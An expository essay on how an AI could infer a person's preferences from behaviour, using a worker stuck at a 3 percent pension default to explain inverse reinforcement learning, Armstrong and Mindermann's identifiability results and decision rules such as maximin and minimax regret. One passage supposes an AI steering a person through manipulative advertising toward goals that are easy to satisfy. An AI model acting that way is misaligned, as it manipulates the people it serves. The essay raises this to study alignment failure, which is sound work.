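# How an AI should act when equally good explanations of a person's behaviour recommend different actions

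## Two explanations of one person's behaviour

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to a new tax or price, and AI researchers use it so that a machine can pursue someone's goals on their behalf without a complete set of instructions. People make mistakes, though, and a mistake can look exactly like a preference. More data does not always show which it is. When an AI cannot tell, and the two explanations call for different help, it needs a rule for deciding what to do.

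Suppose an employer enrolled a worker in a pension plan at 3 percent of pay when she joined, and eight years later she is still at that rate. An AI assistant now manages her finances and must decide whether to use its authority to change the rate.

The preference explanation is that she needs the cash now, for rent or childcare, and would pick 3 percent after careful thought. The mistake explanation is that she wants to save more and means to fill in the form for a higher rate, but inertia stops her. Both predict that she never changes the rate, and eight years of payroll records fit either one perfectly.

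Both explanations are plausible. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, put the usual American default between 3 and 6 percent of pay, though the fund manager Vanguard reported in 2026 that nearly two-thirds of plans now start workers at 4 percent or higher. In a 2001 survey at one large US employer, 68 percent of staff felt they saved too little, 24 percent planned to save more soon, and 3 percent did, which suggests a lot of inertia. But about a third of those employees did not say they saved too little, and Beshears and colleagues also point out that a need for ready cash can be real, for instance when someone is between jobs. The AI can form a hunch about workers in general from these percentages, but they don't establish which kind of worker this one is.

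### Why an AI would look at behaviour at all

People are rather bad at writing down what they want, which limits how much it would help to ask the worker for written instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the written instructions, and each predicted what the person would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the past choices was right 74 percent of the time, against 71 percent for the copy with the instructions. Two past choices were enough for the model to predict as well as it did from the written instructions.

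The three-point gap is modest, and about a quarter of the subjects did better with instructions. Most of it arose because the subjects had difficulty putting their preferences into words, since instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same tasks worked about as well as the choice data. So there is a decent case for learning from behaviour, at least alongside what people say.

For the worker, how this experiment scored agents matters more than its result. An agent scored whenever it matched what the person went on to choose, even if that choice was an error. By that standard, an AI that predicts the worker will stay at 3 percent is right every month, but it has learned nothing about whether to help her move off 3 percent.

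### Reward functions, planners and explanations

Modelling a person as two parts helps separate their preferences from their mistakes. A *reward function* represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* is the process, rational or biased, that turns the reward function into behaviour. An *explanation*, or decomposition, is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed behaviour.

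Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this split a compact notation. Write R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the person's policy, meaning the complete rule that fixes what she does in every situation. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

Any pair that satisfies the equation for the person's actual policy is a possible explanation of her. The worker has at least two:

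p₁(R₁) = p₂(R₂) = "never change the rate"

R₁ gives the low rate the highest value, and p₁ is a rational planner that picks whatever has the highest value. R₂ gives a high rate the highest value, and p₂ is a planner that keeps whatever rate is already in place.

The planner in the second pair, p₂, is so inert that it returns the same policy for every reward function. If p₂ is the right planner, her behaviour carries no information about what she wants, so the claim that she wants to save more must rest on something else. She may have said so, people in her position may usually want it, or someone may have judged that an old age on so little money would be bad for her. That last judgement is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as rational or desirable that we cannot infer from observed behaviour. The preference explanation also needs a normative assumption, which is that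 she chooses rationally.

A milder form of inertia leaves a little more to go on. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, model a person who leaves the default only if the gain from her favourite option is larger than an "as-if" cost of switching. If u is her valuation of the options, d the default, x* the option she likes best and γ the as-if cost, she stays whenever

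u(x*) − u(d) ≤ γ

Her staying therefore shows that she would gain at most γ by switching, but not how much of γ is a cost she would really bear. All of it is if switching takes real effort, none of it is if she stays out of a bias towards the status quo, and part of it is if she overweights the present. An estimate of γ does not distinguish these cases. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) fits American and British saving patterns with a switching cost of about $250, but *Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) observes that such costs may be either an actual loss of welfare or just a convenient modelling device.

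### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function (in chess, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and finds by trial and error a policy that earns a high total reward. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour a good idea. This reward function can guide action in situations that the person never faced, where copying her past behaviour would not help. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The key problem with IRL has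 been known since the field began. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it "degeneracy", meaning that the same observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions.

Most IRL methods fix the planner in advance by assuming that the person maximises expected reward, perhaps with random slips. This is often good enough for a driver choosing a route, but for the worker it assumes the preference explanation from the start. Unlike random slips, inertia does not average out over time, so every further month at 3 percent raises the probability that such a method assigns to her preferring 3 percent. Armstrong and Mindermann note more generally that repeated errors distort inference that allows only for random noise.

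Explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same behaviour in everything an observer can see. Even a rational planner's behaviour can have several such explanations. The best policy does not change if we add a bonus to the reward function for arriving in each situation and subtract the same bonus on departure, with the right discount for time. Rawat and Rust show that reward functions related in this way nevertheless imply different behaviour once the environment changes. An AI that learned the wrong one would predict the person perfectly in the original environment but could fail in a new one.

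An AI that sees only the payroll record, with a default that nobody has changed, cannot tell the two explanations of the worker's behaviour apart. If it could also read her bank statements or ask her a question, it might be able to. But observing more behaviour is not enough in general. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so even a complete record of behaviour is consistent with rival explanations.

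The AI therefore has to choose a *candidate set*, the explanations it still takes seriously when it decides how to act. IRL researchers use a similar concept, the "feasible set", which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines as all the reward functions consistent with a policy under a given model of how the person behaves. The candidate set is broader because the model of behaviour can vary too. The candidate set for the worker contains two explanations, which is already a substantial assumption. It excludes, for example, the explanation that she dislikes money and is trying to get rid of it but does so incompetently.

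### The decision table

Suppose the AI can take one of three actions, and the new rate then stays in force for a year. The table lists how good each action would be for the worker under each explanation.

| Action | Preference explanation | Mistake explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 6 | 4 |
| Raise it a little | 3 | 9 |
| Raise it a lot | 0 | 12 |

The numbers are illustrative. If she needs the cash, each increase takes money she has a better use for. If inertia is holding her back, each increase brings her closer to what she wants, and leaving the rate alone is still worth 4 because she is saving something.

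The table also assumes that both columns share one scale, which is a bigger assumption than it looks. Doubling a whole reward function doesn't change the person's best action, so rescaling is harmless within a single column, as Armstrong and Mindermann note. But it matters when the columns are compared, because no amount of watching the worker would show that a point under one explanation is worth a point under the other.

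*Regret* is how much worse an action does, under one explanation, than the best action under that explanation. For an action a and a reward function R, with b ranging over all the available actions,

regret(a, R) = max R(b) − R(a)

Leaving the rate has no regret under the preference explanation, because it is the best action there. Under the mistake explanation, its regret is 12 − 4 = 8. Regret here means how much worse an action is than the best one available, not how anyone feels afterwards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use the same quantity to choose policies when a reward function is only partly known from limits the user has stated, answers to questions or observations of the user's actions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies it to a finite list of possible models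 that may differ in their reward functions. The table is a very small case of that.

The AI does not need to know which explanation is right when one action *dominates* the others, meaning that it is at least as good as each of them under every explanation in the candidate set, and better than each under at least one. Suppose the AI noticed that the worker's savings sat in a fund with high fees, and that an otherwise identical fund charged less. Moving the money helps her whether she is short of cash or slow with forms, so the AI can move it without settling which is true. Similarly, Goldin and Reck find that if everyone in a workforce prefers the same option, the policymaker should make that option the default, whatever the reason people stick with defaults. Many disagreements between explanations therefore make no difference to what the AI should do. Inattention and status quo bias are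 different mental processes, but if both imply that the worker would be better off at a higher rate, the AI does not need to find out which one she has.

No action in the table dominates the others. Leaving the rate is best in the preference column and worst in the mistake column, and raising it a lot is the reverse. The small rise is best in neither, but no other action beats it in both. A coin toss between the two extreme actions doesn't either, since it yields an average of 3 under the preference explanation and 8 under the mistake explanation, while the small rise yields 3 and 9. Discarding actions that aren't best under any single explanation is therefore a little risky. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) keeps only the policies that are optimal for some feasible reward function, but it works with continuous ranges of reward functions. A range from one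 column to the other would include compromises between them, and the small rise is optimal for some of those. With only the two columns, the same rule would discard the small rise, which is arguably the most sensible action in the table.

The AI needs a rule for choosing an action, and reasonable rules lead to different actions here. *Maximin* means choosing the action whose worst outcome across the candidate set is best, and an AI that follows it leaves the rate unchanged. *Minimax regret* means choosing the action whose largest regret across the candidate set is smallest, and it leads to the small rise. An AI that instead maximises expected value, with probability 0.4 on the preference explanation and 0.6 on the mistake explanation, raises the rate a lot. Those probabilities can't come from the payroll record, which fits both explanations equally well. The disagreement between the rules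 also depends on the scale of the preference column. Doubling every number in that column changes nothing about how the worker behaves, but all three rules then lead to the small rise.

Two other approaches do not require the AI to decide alone from the table. *Deference* means leaving the decision to the worker, so the AI proposes a new rate and she accepts or vetoes it. *Information-gathering* means finding out more before choosing, perhaps by asking how she would pay an unexpected bill. It makes sense when the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from knowing the answer, outweighs the burden of asking.

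## What behaviour and simplicity cannot settle

The decision table has two columns because someone judged that only two explanations of the worker's behaviour were worth including. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no behaviour could have settled that choice, and argued that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the facts equally well, does not settle it either. If they are right, an AI cannot apply any of the decision rules until someone adds assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong.

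### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their setting is favourable to the AI because the AI already knows how the world works and the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. It could learn nothing more by watching her. It only has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The earlier result, that for every policy π and reward function R some planner p satisfies this equation, is their Theorem 1. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The inert planner p₂ is one of these, so it satisfies the equation even for a worker who wants to be poor in old age or who cares only about the colour of her payslip.

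A second part of the theorem holds the planner fixed instead. For any policy that a planner can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce it. So behaviour puts no restriction on the reward function and very little on the planner.

Probabilities do not get round this. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and the sum has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence comes in. Armstrong and Mindermann see here a case of Hume's old point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

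### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its input seems contrived, but preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones. That preference often works in science. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and we draw the smooth one. But Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object, and find that three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as an explanation can be.

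They need a few ingredients. I is the indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward function, and 0 is the reward function that gives every action zero. G is the greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward. D is a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The negative of a planner, −p, treats rewards as punishments, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

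I(0) = π, G(D) = π, (−G)(−D) = π

The first explanation is that the worker wants nothing and acts by reflex. The second is that she wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds. The third is that she hates everything she does and always chooses it anyway. An explanation like the second also arises in ordinary statistical work. Rawat and Rust point out that in the standard model of noisy choice, a reward function equal to the logarithm of each action's probability fits any observed behaviour perfectly.

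No explanation (p, R) that fits can be much shorter than the policy π, because a program that outputs p and R needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to output π. A program that outputs π needs only a few more lines to output any of the absurd explanations: I and 0, G and D, or the negatives of G and D. The absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation that fits can be.

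If a sensible explanation (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the minus signs cancel, and adding them takes hardly any code. So the explanation that the worker wants cash and chooses well fits no better than the explanation that she wants to avoid having cash and chooses as badly as she can, and the two are almost the same length.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd explanations remain even if we also count a program's running time. Penalising only complicated reward functions leaves I and 0, because no reward function is simpler than zero, and penalising only complicated planners leaves G and D. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow hybrids that are indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

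Theorem 1 needs no assumption about simplicity. The results on the three absurd explanations and on the reversed pair are also theorems, but they hold only for programming languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as picking the largest number from a list or changing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is substantially more complex than the absurd ones.

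Their case for the conjecture is that a sensible explanation has to contain a lot of detail about how people go wrong. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. An explanation of their behaviour would have to specify how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The main reason to doubt the conjecture is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might already contain something like goals and a planning routine, so separating the two would add few bits. We would still need some way to tell which parts of the program were the goals.

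Whether the conjecture is true affects how badly a simplicity prior would mislead an AI. The usual prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a sensible explanation only 20 bits longer than an absurd one starts out about a million times less probable. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is about as simple as the absurd ones, and the prior still does not single it out.

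### What more observation can cure

Behaviour can fail to determine a reward function for different reasons, some of them harmless. For example, behaviour does not determine the function's scale, but this causes problems only when explanations are compared.

Seeing a person in too few environments is a problem that can be solved. If the motorway is both the fastest route and the flattest, a driver who always takes it may like speed or dislike hills. Seeing which route the driver takes when the motorway is closed may tell us which. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that no amount of data from one environment removes this kind of ambiguity. But Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward function up to a constant. Both results assume that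 the person is rational, apart from random variation of a known form.

Without that assumption, new environments may not help. What the person does in a new environment becomes part of a longer policy, and Theorem 1 applies to that policy too. Suppose the worker changes jobs and her new employer enrols her at 8 percent. If she stays at 8 percent, that counts against the simple preference explanation, since a rational worker who needed the cash would have gone back to 3 percent. It would also make p₂ more likely, but p₂ is compatible with her wanting anything, so her staying would not show that she wants to save more.

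A similar ambiguity arises when the AI does not know what the person has experienced. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who repeatedly choose between options that either succeed or fail, and who learn from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but a biased person mistakes 40 percent of its failures for successes. She experiences a success rate of 70 percent, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 70 percent of the time.

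Biechy and colleagues proved that the two produce identical patterns of choice however long the AI watches. In simulations with 10,000 choice histories of each type, some as long as 800 choices, their classifiers did no better than chance at telling the types apart (accuracy 0.500 ± 0.003). An observer who also saw the payoffs could separate them. The proof covers only a bias of fixed strength. They leave open whether watching choices is enough to identify confirmation bias, which in their model grows stronger as a person becomes more certain.

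### What this does to the decision rules

Suppose the AI tries to do without normative assumptions and includes the reversed explanations in its candidate set. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can use only R₁, the preference column of the decision table, and its negative.

| Action | R₁ | −R₁ | Average | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 6 | −6 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
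| Raise it a little | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Raise it a lot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the AI gives weight q to R₁ and 1 − q to the other reward function, −R₁, an action a is worth (2q − 1)R₁(a). At equal weights, every action is worth zero, so the AI has no reason to choose one over another. If q is even slightly above 1/2, the AI maximises R₁, and if q is even slightly below, it minimises R₁.

An AI that uses maximin picks the action whose value is closest to zero, because the worst value of any action is −|R₁(a)|. Here that means raising the rate a lot, which is the worst action for a worker who needs the cash. The zero point is also arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from every number in R₁ doesn't change her preferences, but it makes the small rise worth zero under both explanations, so maximin picks that instead.

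The minimax regret choice does not depend on the zero point. It is the small rise, which has a largest regret of 3. No action has a lower largest regret, because any action's regrets under R₁ and −R₁ add up to 6, the gap between the best and worst values of R₁, so at least one of them must be 3 or more.

The same reasoning gives a general bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Let π now be the AI's own policy, and let R range over all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Then

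max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R)

Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could incur. By Theorem 1, the person's behaviour cannot rule that reward function out. This result covers the worst case across every conceivable goal, including goals that nobody has, so an AI would not necessarily do this badly in practice. But it shows that caution alone offers little protection when every reward function remains a candidate.

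Ruling out −R₁ as absurd would be a mistake, because it ranks the three actions in the same order as the mistake column of the original table, and wanting to save more is reasonable. The absurd part is the planner paired with it, which deliberately picks the worst option. Normative assumptions therefore have to cover planners and reward functions together.

If an AI can influence a person, giving absurd explanations of their behaviour a low probability, instead of excluding them, may not be enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that can change what someone pursues, for example through manipulative advertising. Suppose the AI assigns a small probability to the explanation that whatever the person pursues after the change is what they really want in that condition. It may then expect to gain by steering them towards a goal that is very easy to satisfy, if this does little damage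 to their original goal.

Every rule, including deferring to the worker or asking her a question, relies on assumptions that someone has already made to narrow the set of candidate explanations. Her vetoes and answers are part of her policy, so if she always chooses what she likes least, a veto means that she likes the proposal. An AI could instead defer to her because people are entitled to make decisions about their own pensions, but that is a normative assumption too.

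### Three objections

One objection, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, is that the simplicity results depend on the choice of programming language. We could design a language in which the sensible explanation of a person is the one-character program "0" and all its rivals are enormously long programs. The complexity of an object differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

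This is a fair objection to the claim that simplicity *cannot* favour sensible explanations. Even in a reasonable language, two explanations that are "about equally complex" can differ by a constant, and a gap of ten bits between (p, R) and (−p, −R) would favour the shorter one by about a thousand to one. But the shorter one need not be the sensible one. To make sure that it is, we would have to build a language around our views of what people want and how they go wrong, and the preference for the sensible explanation would then come from those views rather than from simplicity.

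People also seem able to judge each other's goals and mistakes. They do it constantly and often agree. If Theorem 1 made this task hopeless, it would be hopeless for people too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the theorem applies to people, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

I think this objection is good news for anyone building an AI, since it suggests where to look for assumptions, but the agreement has limits.

 

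Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An AI that relies on people's shared assumptions will therefore have fewer to rely on in contested cases, which probably include whether a worker at 3 percent is making a mistake.

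The remaining objection is that behaviour is not the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and would lose to Bob only if he held two particular cards. Alice calls, even though Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the winning cards. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

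If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if the chance was below a half. Facts about how a person decides can therefore separate explanations that fit the person's behaviour equally well, and Theorem 1 does not rule this out. But the code helps only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Even clear evidence would need interpreting, since proof that the worker had never thought about her pension would support the mistake explanation only if we assume that a choice made without thinking about it does not express a preference.

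### Inferring preferences and biases together

In practice, researchers make assumptions that rule out some explanations, then use the data to choose among the rest. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) specified particular biases in advance, such as a tendency to overweight the near future, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the process by which a person turns preferences into actions. They assumed either that the person is close to rational apart from random noise, or that the AI has already seen how people behave in some tasks where it knows what they want.

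Knowing what someone wants makes the problem much easier. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that each server wants to win the game, which hardly anyone would dispute. They could then infer what the servers believed about the effect of serving in different directions.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) takes the same approach to forgetfulness. Its simulated user has to look at an object in a maze, remember it and walk to the matching exit, but may forget the object at any step. The AI knows the goal, the maze and the form that forgetting takes, so it has to infer only the rate of forgetting. The average error in its estimate of that rate fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and ended at 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant that used these estimates learned not to intervene when users had good memories, to remind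 moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and to give the most forgetful users direct advice.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what drivers fail to notice, again taking the reward function as known. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less well. They also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving for each.

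In one scenario they also ran standard IRL on a driver who tended to overlook ice. It attributed the driving to a preference for ice, and the resulting policy was erratic and sometimes missed the goal. This suggests that mistakes and preferences can show up differently in behaviour. But the IRL method could adjust only a bonus for driving on ice, the discount rate and the amount of noise. With an unrestricted reward function it could have fitted the driver's choices much better, so the restriction explains much of the result.

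In both studies, the simulated people had exactly the kind of flaw the method assumed. The results show that such assumptions are strong enough to identify a bias, but not that they are true of real people.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from the other end, with assumptions about mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It usually assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

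logistic(β(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Developers normally use one value of β throughout. Horter and colleagues lower it whenever an AI judge considers a choice likely to reflect a known bias, so that the choice counts for less. They assume that people have true preferences which such biases obscure.

They tested the method on questions about 29 biases, with simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The trained model gave the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training and 1.8 percent after training with a fixed β. The gain depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. The improvement over the fixed-β model was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy,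 but there was almost no improvement for the four that it detected less than 55 percent of the time.

Horter and colleagues faced a small version of the problem of R and −R. On some biases the judge was systematically wrong about which answer was the biased one, so they used 20 labelled examples per bias to work out when to reverse its verdicts. They needed the labels because a judge that is reliably wrong is as consistent as one that is reliably right. Their questions came with an answer key, but there is none for whether the worker should save more.

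*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and flaws together, but in language models rather than people. Three models played three games about sharing and conserving resources, with 500 scenarios per game. The preferences are weights on a player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. The flaws are imprecise choice, discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and random lapses.

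Estimating preferences and planning together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and a model fitted to one game helped to predict behaviour in the others. Predictive accuracy cannot distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions, but the experimenters could also check the inferred preferences against the priorities they had instructed the language models to hold. Across 24 different profiles, the preferences broadly matched the instructions. Researchers studying people have no such instructions to check against.

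Abels and colleagues rule out the reversed explanations through assumptions that are easy to miss in the mathematics. They do not allow the precision of choice to be negative, so no player can prefer an action because it is worse, and they do not allow negative weights on payoffs or the environment. These restrictions are sensible, but they do not come from the data.

Their model also counts repetition as a flaw, but whether it is one is the question in the worker's case. We can reasonably assume that she is not trying to fail and that she cares about having money at some point in her life. Those assumptions rule out the reversed explanations, but both columns of the original table remain.

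## Guarding against the worst case

The argument for guarding against the worst case is that an AI that cannot rule out either column of the table would have to invent a probability for each explanation before it could choose the action with the highest expected value. The payroll record fits both explanations equally well, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds the AI started with. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, make the same point about economic data. Data never update a prior over something they cannot identify, so the prior keeps influencing the decision however much data is collected.

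Inventing a probability is worse when someone else bears the consequences. If the worker bets her own savings on a hunch, she at least relies on her own judgement. But if the AI raises her rate a lot because a developer gave the mistake explanation a probability of 0.6, she may run short of rent money over a number she never saw and might have rejected. Manski (2023) makes a similar complaint about "incredible certitude" in public policy planning, where researchers have generally assumed that the planner knows enough to find the best action.

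In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagines defending a cautious choice to a critic who has a tip from his broker that another choice is better. Savage can reply that he can lose at most a certain small amount, that the critic can check this, and that the critic's own choice has no such limit. When the critic objects that Savage's own probabilities favour the other choice, Savage answers that those probabilities are too vague to act on, whereas he is quite sure of the limit on his loss. This is a good defence for an AI that has to answer to a worker, because the worker can check the limit without sharing any of the AI's beliefs.

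Savage thought the defence worked only when the limit was small compared with the possible losses from other serious options. He also came to doubt the whole approach, and in his preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald made worst-case reasoning central to the theory of statistical decisions. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes his 1950 statement that a minimax solution is generally reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. According to Savage, Wald never argued for the rule beyond remarking that it might appeal to some people. Wald's version minimises the largest loss, which amounts to maximin, while Savage's minimises the largest regret.

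| Action | Worst value | Regret if preference | Regret if mistake | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Raise it a little | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise it a lot | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

An AI using maximin therefore leaves the rate unchanged, which guarantees the worker at least 4 points. If it uses minimax regret instead, it chooses the small rise, which keeps her within 3 points of what the best action would give her.

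An AI that uses maximin can guarantee a higher average value if it may choose by lottery. If it leaves the rate with probability t and otherwise raises it a little, the average value is 3 + 3t under the preference explanation and 9 − 5t under the mistake explanation. Both equal 5.25 when t is 3/4. No other lottery guarantees more. This is because, if the preference explanation had probability 5/8, leaving the rate and the small rise would each have an expected value of 5.25 and the large rise 4.5, so no mixture of the three could average more than 5.25.

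However, the guarantee holds only on average. Once the AI has drawn the lot, the worker has either the old rate or the slightly higher one, and the worst case is again 4 or 3. The worker can actually receive the average if the AI can spread the hedge over time, for example by leaving the rate alone for nine months of the year and raising it for three, provided that the benefits add up over the months. An AI in charge of a thousand similar workers could raise the rate for 250 of them. A lottery doesn't reduce the minimax regret here, because every mixture has a regret above 3 under at least one explanation.

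Savage preferred regret because maximin can make evidence worthless. In his example, a man is about to climb a ladder that may be defective. If he buys a new ladder, he loses 1 point either way. If he uses the old one, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Maximin leads him to buy a new ladder, and no fallible test of the old one can change that, because even a tiny chance of trusting a defective ladder lowers his worst expected result below −1. Regret avoids this because following a test that errs once in a hundred times keeps his expected regret to at most 0.09, whereas always buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one is sound.

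The worker's case differs from the ladder's only because of where we put the zero in the preference column. Suppose the AI can ask her a question whose answer points to the right explanation nine times in ten. It could leave the rate after one answer and raise it a little after the other. Following the answer in this way is worth at least 5.7 on average, which beats the lottery, so an AI using maximin would use the answer. Subtracting 3 from every number in the preference column doesn't change her preferences, but leaving the rate is then worth at least 3, while following the answer guarantees an average of only 2.7. The AI would now ignore her answer, however accurate it was, unless it was never wrong. Minimax regret avoids this because moving the zero doesn't change any of the regrets.

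Savage also interprets minimax regret as a rule for groups whose members want the same thing but disagree about the facts. Suppose one adviser is sure that the worker needs the cash and another is sure that she has never got round to filling in the form. Both think the small rise is at most 3 points worse for her than the best action, while every other action is at least 6 points worse according to at least one of them. The rule therefore recommends the small rise, and would still do so if nine advisers held one opinion and only one held the other. Savage admits that this makes it "flagrantly undemocratic".

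### A range of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, which is wasteful if the AI knows a little about them. Savage gives the example of an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same largest regret, so minimax regret leads to a coin toss, even though almost anyone would have thought it a bad bet.

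Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for partial knowledge. Their rule, *maxmin expected utility*, uses a set C of probability distributions that the AI cannot choose between. The AI values each action at its lowest expected value across the set and takes the action for which this is highest:

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[value of a]

If C contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected value. If C contains every distribution, it is maximin.

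Suppose evidence about other workers justifies a probability q for the preference explanation of somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and nothing more precise.

| Action | Expected value | Lowest expected value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 4 + 2q | 4.6 (at q = 0.3) |
| Raise it a little | 9 − 6q | 4.8 (at q = 0.7) |
| Raise it a lot | 12 − 12q | 3.6 (at q = 0.7) |

The small rise is narrowly the best option. The AI judges different actions by different ends of the range for q, without having to believe that q is 0.3 or 0.7.

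Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a preference between actions takes this form exactly when it satisfies five axioms. A sixth axiom, that the decision maker prefers at least one action to another, makes the set C unique. Three of the five are familiar from ordinary expected utility: the decision maker can compare any two actions and their preferences never form a cycle, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an action that is at least as good whatever the truth is must be at least as good overall.

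*Uncertainty aversion* is the axiom that makes the rule cautious. If the decision maker is indifferent between two actions, a lottery between them must be at least as good as either. Suppose we widen the range of q to 0.25–0.75. Leaving the rate unchanged and raising it slightly then each have a lowest expected value of 4.5, while a fair coin toss between them has a lowest expected value of 5. The toss is better because each action does relatively well where the other does badly, so mixing them makes the expected value depend less on which explanation is true.

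The remaining axiom, *certainty independence*, limits how much hedging can affect the ranking. If the decision maker prefers one action to another, mixing both with the same sure outcome must not reverse the preference. Ordinary expected utility requires the same for mixing with any action, which leaves no room for hedging. In the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the AI prefers the small rise to leaving the rate because its lowest expected value is 4.8 rather than 4.6. If each is mixed half and half with the small rise, the small rise stays at 4.8, but leaving the rate becomes a coin toss between the two actions with a lowest expected value of 5.1, so the preference reverses. An AI with a single probability could never prefer the toss to both actions, because the average of two values cannot be larger than both.

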